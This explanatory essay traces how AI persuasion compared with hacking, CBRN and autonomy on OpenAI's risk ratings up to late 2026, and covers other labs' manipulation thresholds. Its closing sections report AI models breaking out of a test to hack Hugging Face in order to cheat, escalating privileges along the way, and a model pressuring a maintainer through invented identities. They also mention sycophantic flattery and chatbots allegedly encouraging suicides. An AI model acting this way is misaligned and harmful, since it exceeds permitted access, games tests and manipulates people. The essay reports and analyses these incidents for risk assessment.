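| Autonomy | Carries out varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks on a small project | Does open-ended AI research that would be a significant step towards improving itself |

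A medium rating requires only a common skill in persuasion but a rare one in cybersecurity and CBRN. A model that matched an ordinary adult in every respect would rate medium for persuasion, because an ordinary adult is the standard there. It would rate low for cybersecurity and CBRN, because an ordinary adult can't speed up a professional hacker or advise a weapons scientist.

OpenAI had reason to worry about a skill as common as persuasion because AI could supply it cheaply. A model rated medium would give campaigners and scammers something like a "large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce".

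The persuasion scale had a very large gap above medium, with no level for a professional persuader, so a model that beat champion debaters in short chats would probably still have rated medium. A critical rating meant that a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, which is close to what Yudkowsky imagined in the AI-box games.

A medium rating also changed little, since OpenAI's rules let it release any model rated medium or below. A forum post with the same title as OpenAI's report, *GPT-4o System Card*, complained that the medium thresholds "don't matter at all" and that the high ones were alarmingly high.

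### How GPT-4o earned its rating

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) calls the persuasion rating "borderline". The company compared articles and chatbots made with GPT-4o against articles by professional writers, on political topics such as abortion and immigration. GPT-4o was no more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of 12 comparisons, and OpenAI judged that it had narrowly crossed a threshold registered in advance.

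OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice as only a low risk for persuasion. In a test with more than 3,800 Americans, a spoken conversation with it had an effect of 5.7% on which party people said they would support, compared with 8.9% for a conversation with a person. A week later, the effects were 0.8% and 1.8%.

The low ratings for hacking and autonomy were clear-cut. OpenAI tested hacking with 172 challenges from "capture the flag" contests, in which contestants search deliberately vulnerable systems for a hidden piece of text. GPT-4o had ten attempts at each challenge and solved 19% of the high-school ones, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones. It also failed all 100 trials of tasks an AI would need to complete to copy itself and acquire resources on its own, often because it got stuck on simple mistakes.

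### How the other ratings rose

The table draws on OpenAI's system cards and two news reports, The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels, stopped rating persuasion, and replaced the autonomy category with a narrower one, the ability to speed up AI research.

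| Model | Date | Persuasion | CBRN (from April 2025, biology and chemistry) | Cybersecurity | Autonomy (from April 2025, self-improvement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| o1-preview and o1 | September and December 2024 | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
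| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Not rated | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Not rated | High | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Not rated | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Not rated | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Not rated | High | Critical | High |

Persuasion reached medium first, but CBRN followed about five weeks later, autonomy after six months and cybersecurity after six and a half.

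Persuasion's lead was probably longer than the ratings show, because it was already at medium when OpenAI published the first ones. GPT-4, released in March 2023, did at least as well as ordinary people in the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran, which roughly meets the medium standard. It would presumably have rated low in the other categories, since the later GPT-4o did. If we count from GPT-4's release, persuasion reached medium about a year and a half before CBRN and almost two years before cybersecurity.

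Persuasion lost its lead because technical skills improved much faster, while persuasiveness barely changed on OpenAI's test with old forum posts. Six months after GPT-4o's rating, deep research solved 82% of the high-school hacking challenges, 55% of the college ones and 47% of the professional ones without using the web. The challenges and the number of attempts differed slightly, but not enough to explain the jump from GPT-4o's 1% on the professional challenges to 47%. OpenAI cautioned that these contests are easier than real attacks, because the contestant knows that a flaw exists and gets a hint about where to start.

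The order is different at the High level. Biology and chemistry reached it first, in July 2025. Cybersecurity seems to have followed in February 2026, when OpenAI introduced safeguards for that level with a coding model called GPT-5.3 Codex, according to the review site AI Productivity. Self-improvement came third, in November. Persuasion had not reached High when OpenAI stopped rating it, and nothing since then suggests that a chatbot can persuade a whole country. If OpenAI had kept the category and its definitions, persuasion would probably have been the first to reach Medium and the last to reach High.

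The dates for biology need some caution, because OpenAI gives a High rating when it can't rule the ability out. OpenAI says it decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how uncertain a model's ability can be. Astra scored 63% on one set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the experts' 80%. But it had refused to answer many of them, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. The company says laboratory studies may yet change its conclusion.

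OpenAI made a stronger claim when it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. It concluded that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

### Why OpenAI stopped rating persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits the ratings to abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit the criteria and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead rely on rules for how its models behave, limits on using them for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

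An ability now had to meet five criteria: its harm had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI didn't apply these one by one to persuasion. The last criterion is the hardest for persuasion to meet, because opinions usually shift slowly and people can change them back. In the contest with expert persuaders, AI's effect had mostly faded within months.

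Persuasion seems to meet OpenAI's criterion for a new harm, even though governments and companies could already pay people to persuade voters. OpenAI counts a harm as new if AI makes it possible at a scale or cost that was previously out of reach, and AI could hold millions of tailored conversations at almost no cost.

OpenAI also didn't explain what had changed since 2023, when it wrote that persuasion at the "critical" level would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets. Such harm would surely be severe. OpenAI could have kept a threshold for critical persuasion while accepting that no existing model was close to reaching it, as it did for the most dangerous biological abilities.

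Nine days after the announcement, OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o that flattered its users. Keeping the old rating would not have prevented this, because the tests measured how well a model could argue. But the episode showed that a model could have a bad influence on people without anyone misusing it, and investigations of misuse are a poor way to catch that.

OpenAI kept part of the old category under other names. Its 2023 persuasion tests included deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information. The 2025 framework mentions social engineering when describing long-range autonomy, and deception when describing how a model might undermine its safeguards. OpenAI studies both areas but has set no thresholds for them. It mainly dropped the attempt to measure how much a model can change people's opinions.

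### Manipulation in other frameworks

In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. It applies to models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company judged that Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, had not reached the threshold. In the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, the model changed people's minds, but instructing it to manipulate them made little difference on public policy, which shows how hard it is to decide where to set such a threshold.

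Shanghai AI Laboratory also kept persuasion as a risk category. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, it reports that newer reasoning models are much better at persuasion than earlier ones. The lab also trained models to resist persuasion, which reduced shifts in their opinions by up to 62%. This training could protect AI agents that deal with other agents, but it doesn't protect people from persuasive AI.

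The European Union prompted OpenAI to include manipulation in its risk documents again. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess, alongside cyberattacks, CBRN and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the code and with Californian law, covers all four. It sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

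Monitoring a model's use after release is reasonable for the examples OpenAI gives, such as influence operations and interference in elections. A propaganda campaign's effect depends on how widely it spreads, which a test before release can't measure, and the company can close the accounts behind it. Monitoring is less useful when one conversation is enough to cause harm, for instance if an agent talks an engineer into approving harmful code. The company also can't monitor someone who downloads a model and runs it privately.

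### First to match ordinary people

The easier standard for persuasion makes its lead in OpenAI's ratings look larger than it was. Most adults have no training in hacking and would probably solve very few of the high-school challenges. GPT-4o solved nearly one in five, so it may already have been better at hacking than most people when OpenAI rated its hacking risk low.

Persuasion did come well before autonomy. GPT-4 could debate about as well as people when models still failed at long tasks that need more patience than skill. METR, the group Barnes founded, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled people. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 METR put it at up to 27 hours, though on a different set of tasks. That is still far short of the months-long plans Barnes had in mind in 2021, so the order she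 thought possible has held for ordinary persuasion but hasn't been shown for her more demanding scenarios.

Persuasion also differs from hacking in that an ordinary level of skill is enough to do harm. A fraudster can use a cheap persuader of average ability, while a hacker who can solve only a fifth of the exercises set for schoolchildren is no threat. Persuasion was early in the sense that it was the first of these skills to reach a level at which someone could do harm with it.

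### First to surpass experts

The dates here reflect when researchers ran the tests as much as when the models improved. The contest with champion debaters and canvassers began only in October 2025, and AI might have won an earlier one. By March 2025, the Zurich accounts had already outdone most of ChangeMyView's top users.

In biology, o3-mini and later models had beaten the expert score on one published set of laboratory questions by February 2025. On a second set, PhD scientists scored a median of 42%, while deep research scored 28% and GPT-6 Astra, a year and a half later, scored about 41%. On a third set, about problems in virology experiments, Astra scored 56%, while specialists averaged 22%. Depending on the questions used, AI either surpassed biologists by early 2025 or has not done so yet, and none of these tests involves working in a laboratory.

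AI began to rival security experts later. In July 2026, Claude, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures that specialists had reviewed for two years. GPT-6 Astra received its Critical rating that September.

It is unclear which skill AI first surpassed the experts in, but as of late 2026 it looks more broadly capable at hacking than at persuasion. OpenAI's Critical rating covers finding and exploiting a flaw in systems that people are trying to protect. AI beat the debaters only in short text chats.

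### First to cause serious harm

No AI system has yet caused harm on the scale OpenAI calls severe, through persuasion or anything else, but two smaller incidents in July 2026 allow a rough comparison. In one, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on a hacking test (OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026)). Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes how they used a malicious dataset to run their own code on the company's systems, then gained more privileges and moved through its internal network. The models stole no customer data. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test.

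In the other incident, Mythos 5 tried to pressure a software maintainer using invented identities. That attempt failed, while the break-in succeeded without the AI having to persuade anyone. The break-in matters for the argument that an AI might need people to do what it can't, because it showed that an AI could by then get into a well-known company's systems by technical means alone. Two incidents can't show which route is generally easier, but they suggest that persuasion was AI's main way of acting on the world for only a short time.

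Families have sued AI companies over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged, and some of those deaths came long before the break-in at Hugging Face. If the families are right, influence over people caused grave harm first. That influence came through long, intimate conversations, which are very unlike the political arguments that researchers usually test.

Harm from persuasion is also easier to miss. Hugging Face could reconstruct more than 17,000 events from the intrusion, but someone who loses their savings to a convincing email usually can't find out whether a person or an AI wrote it.
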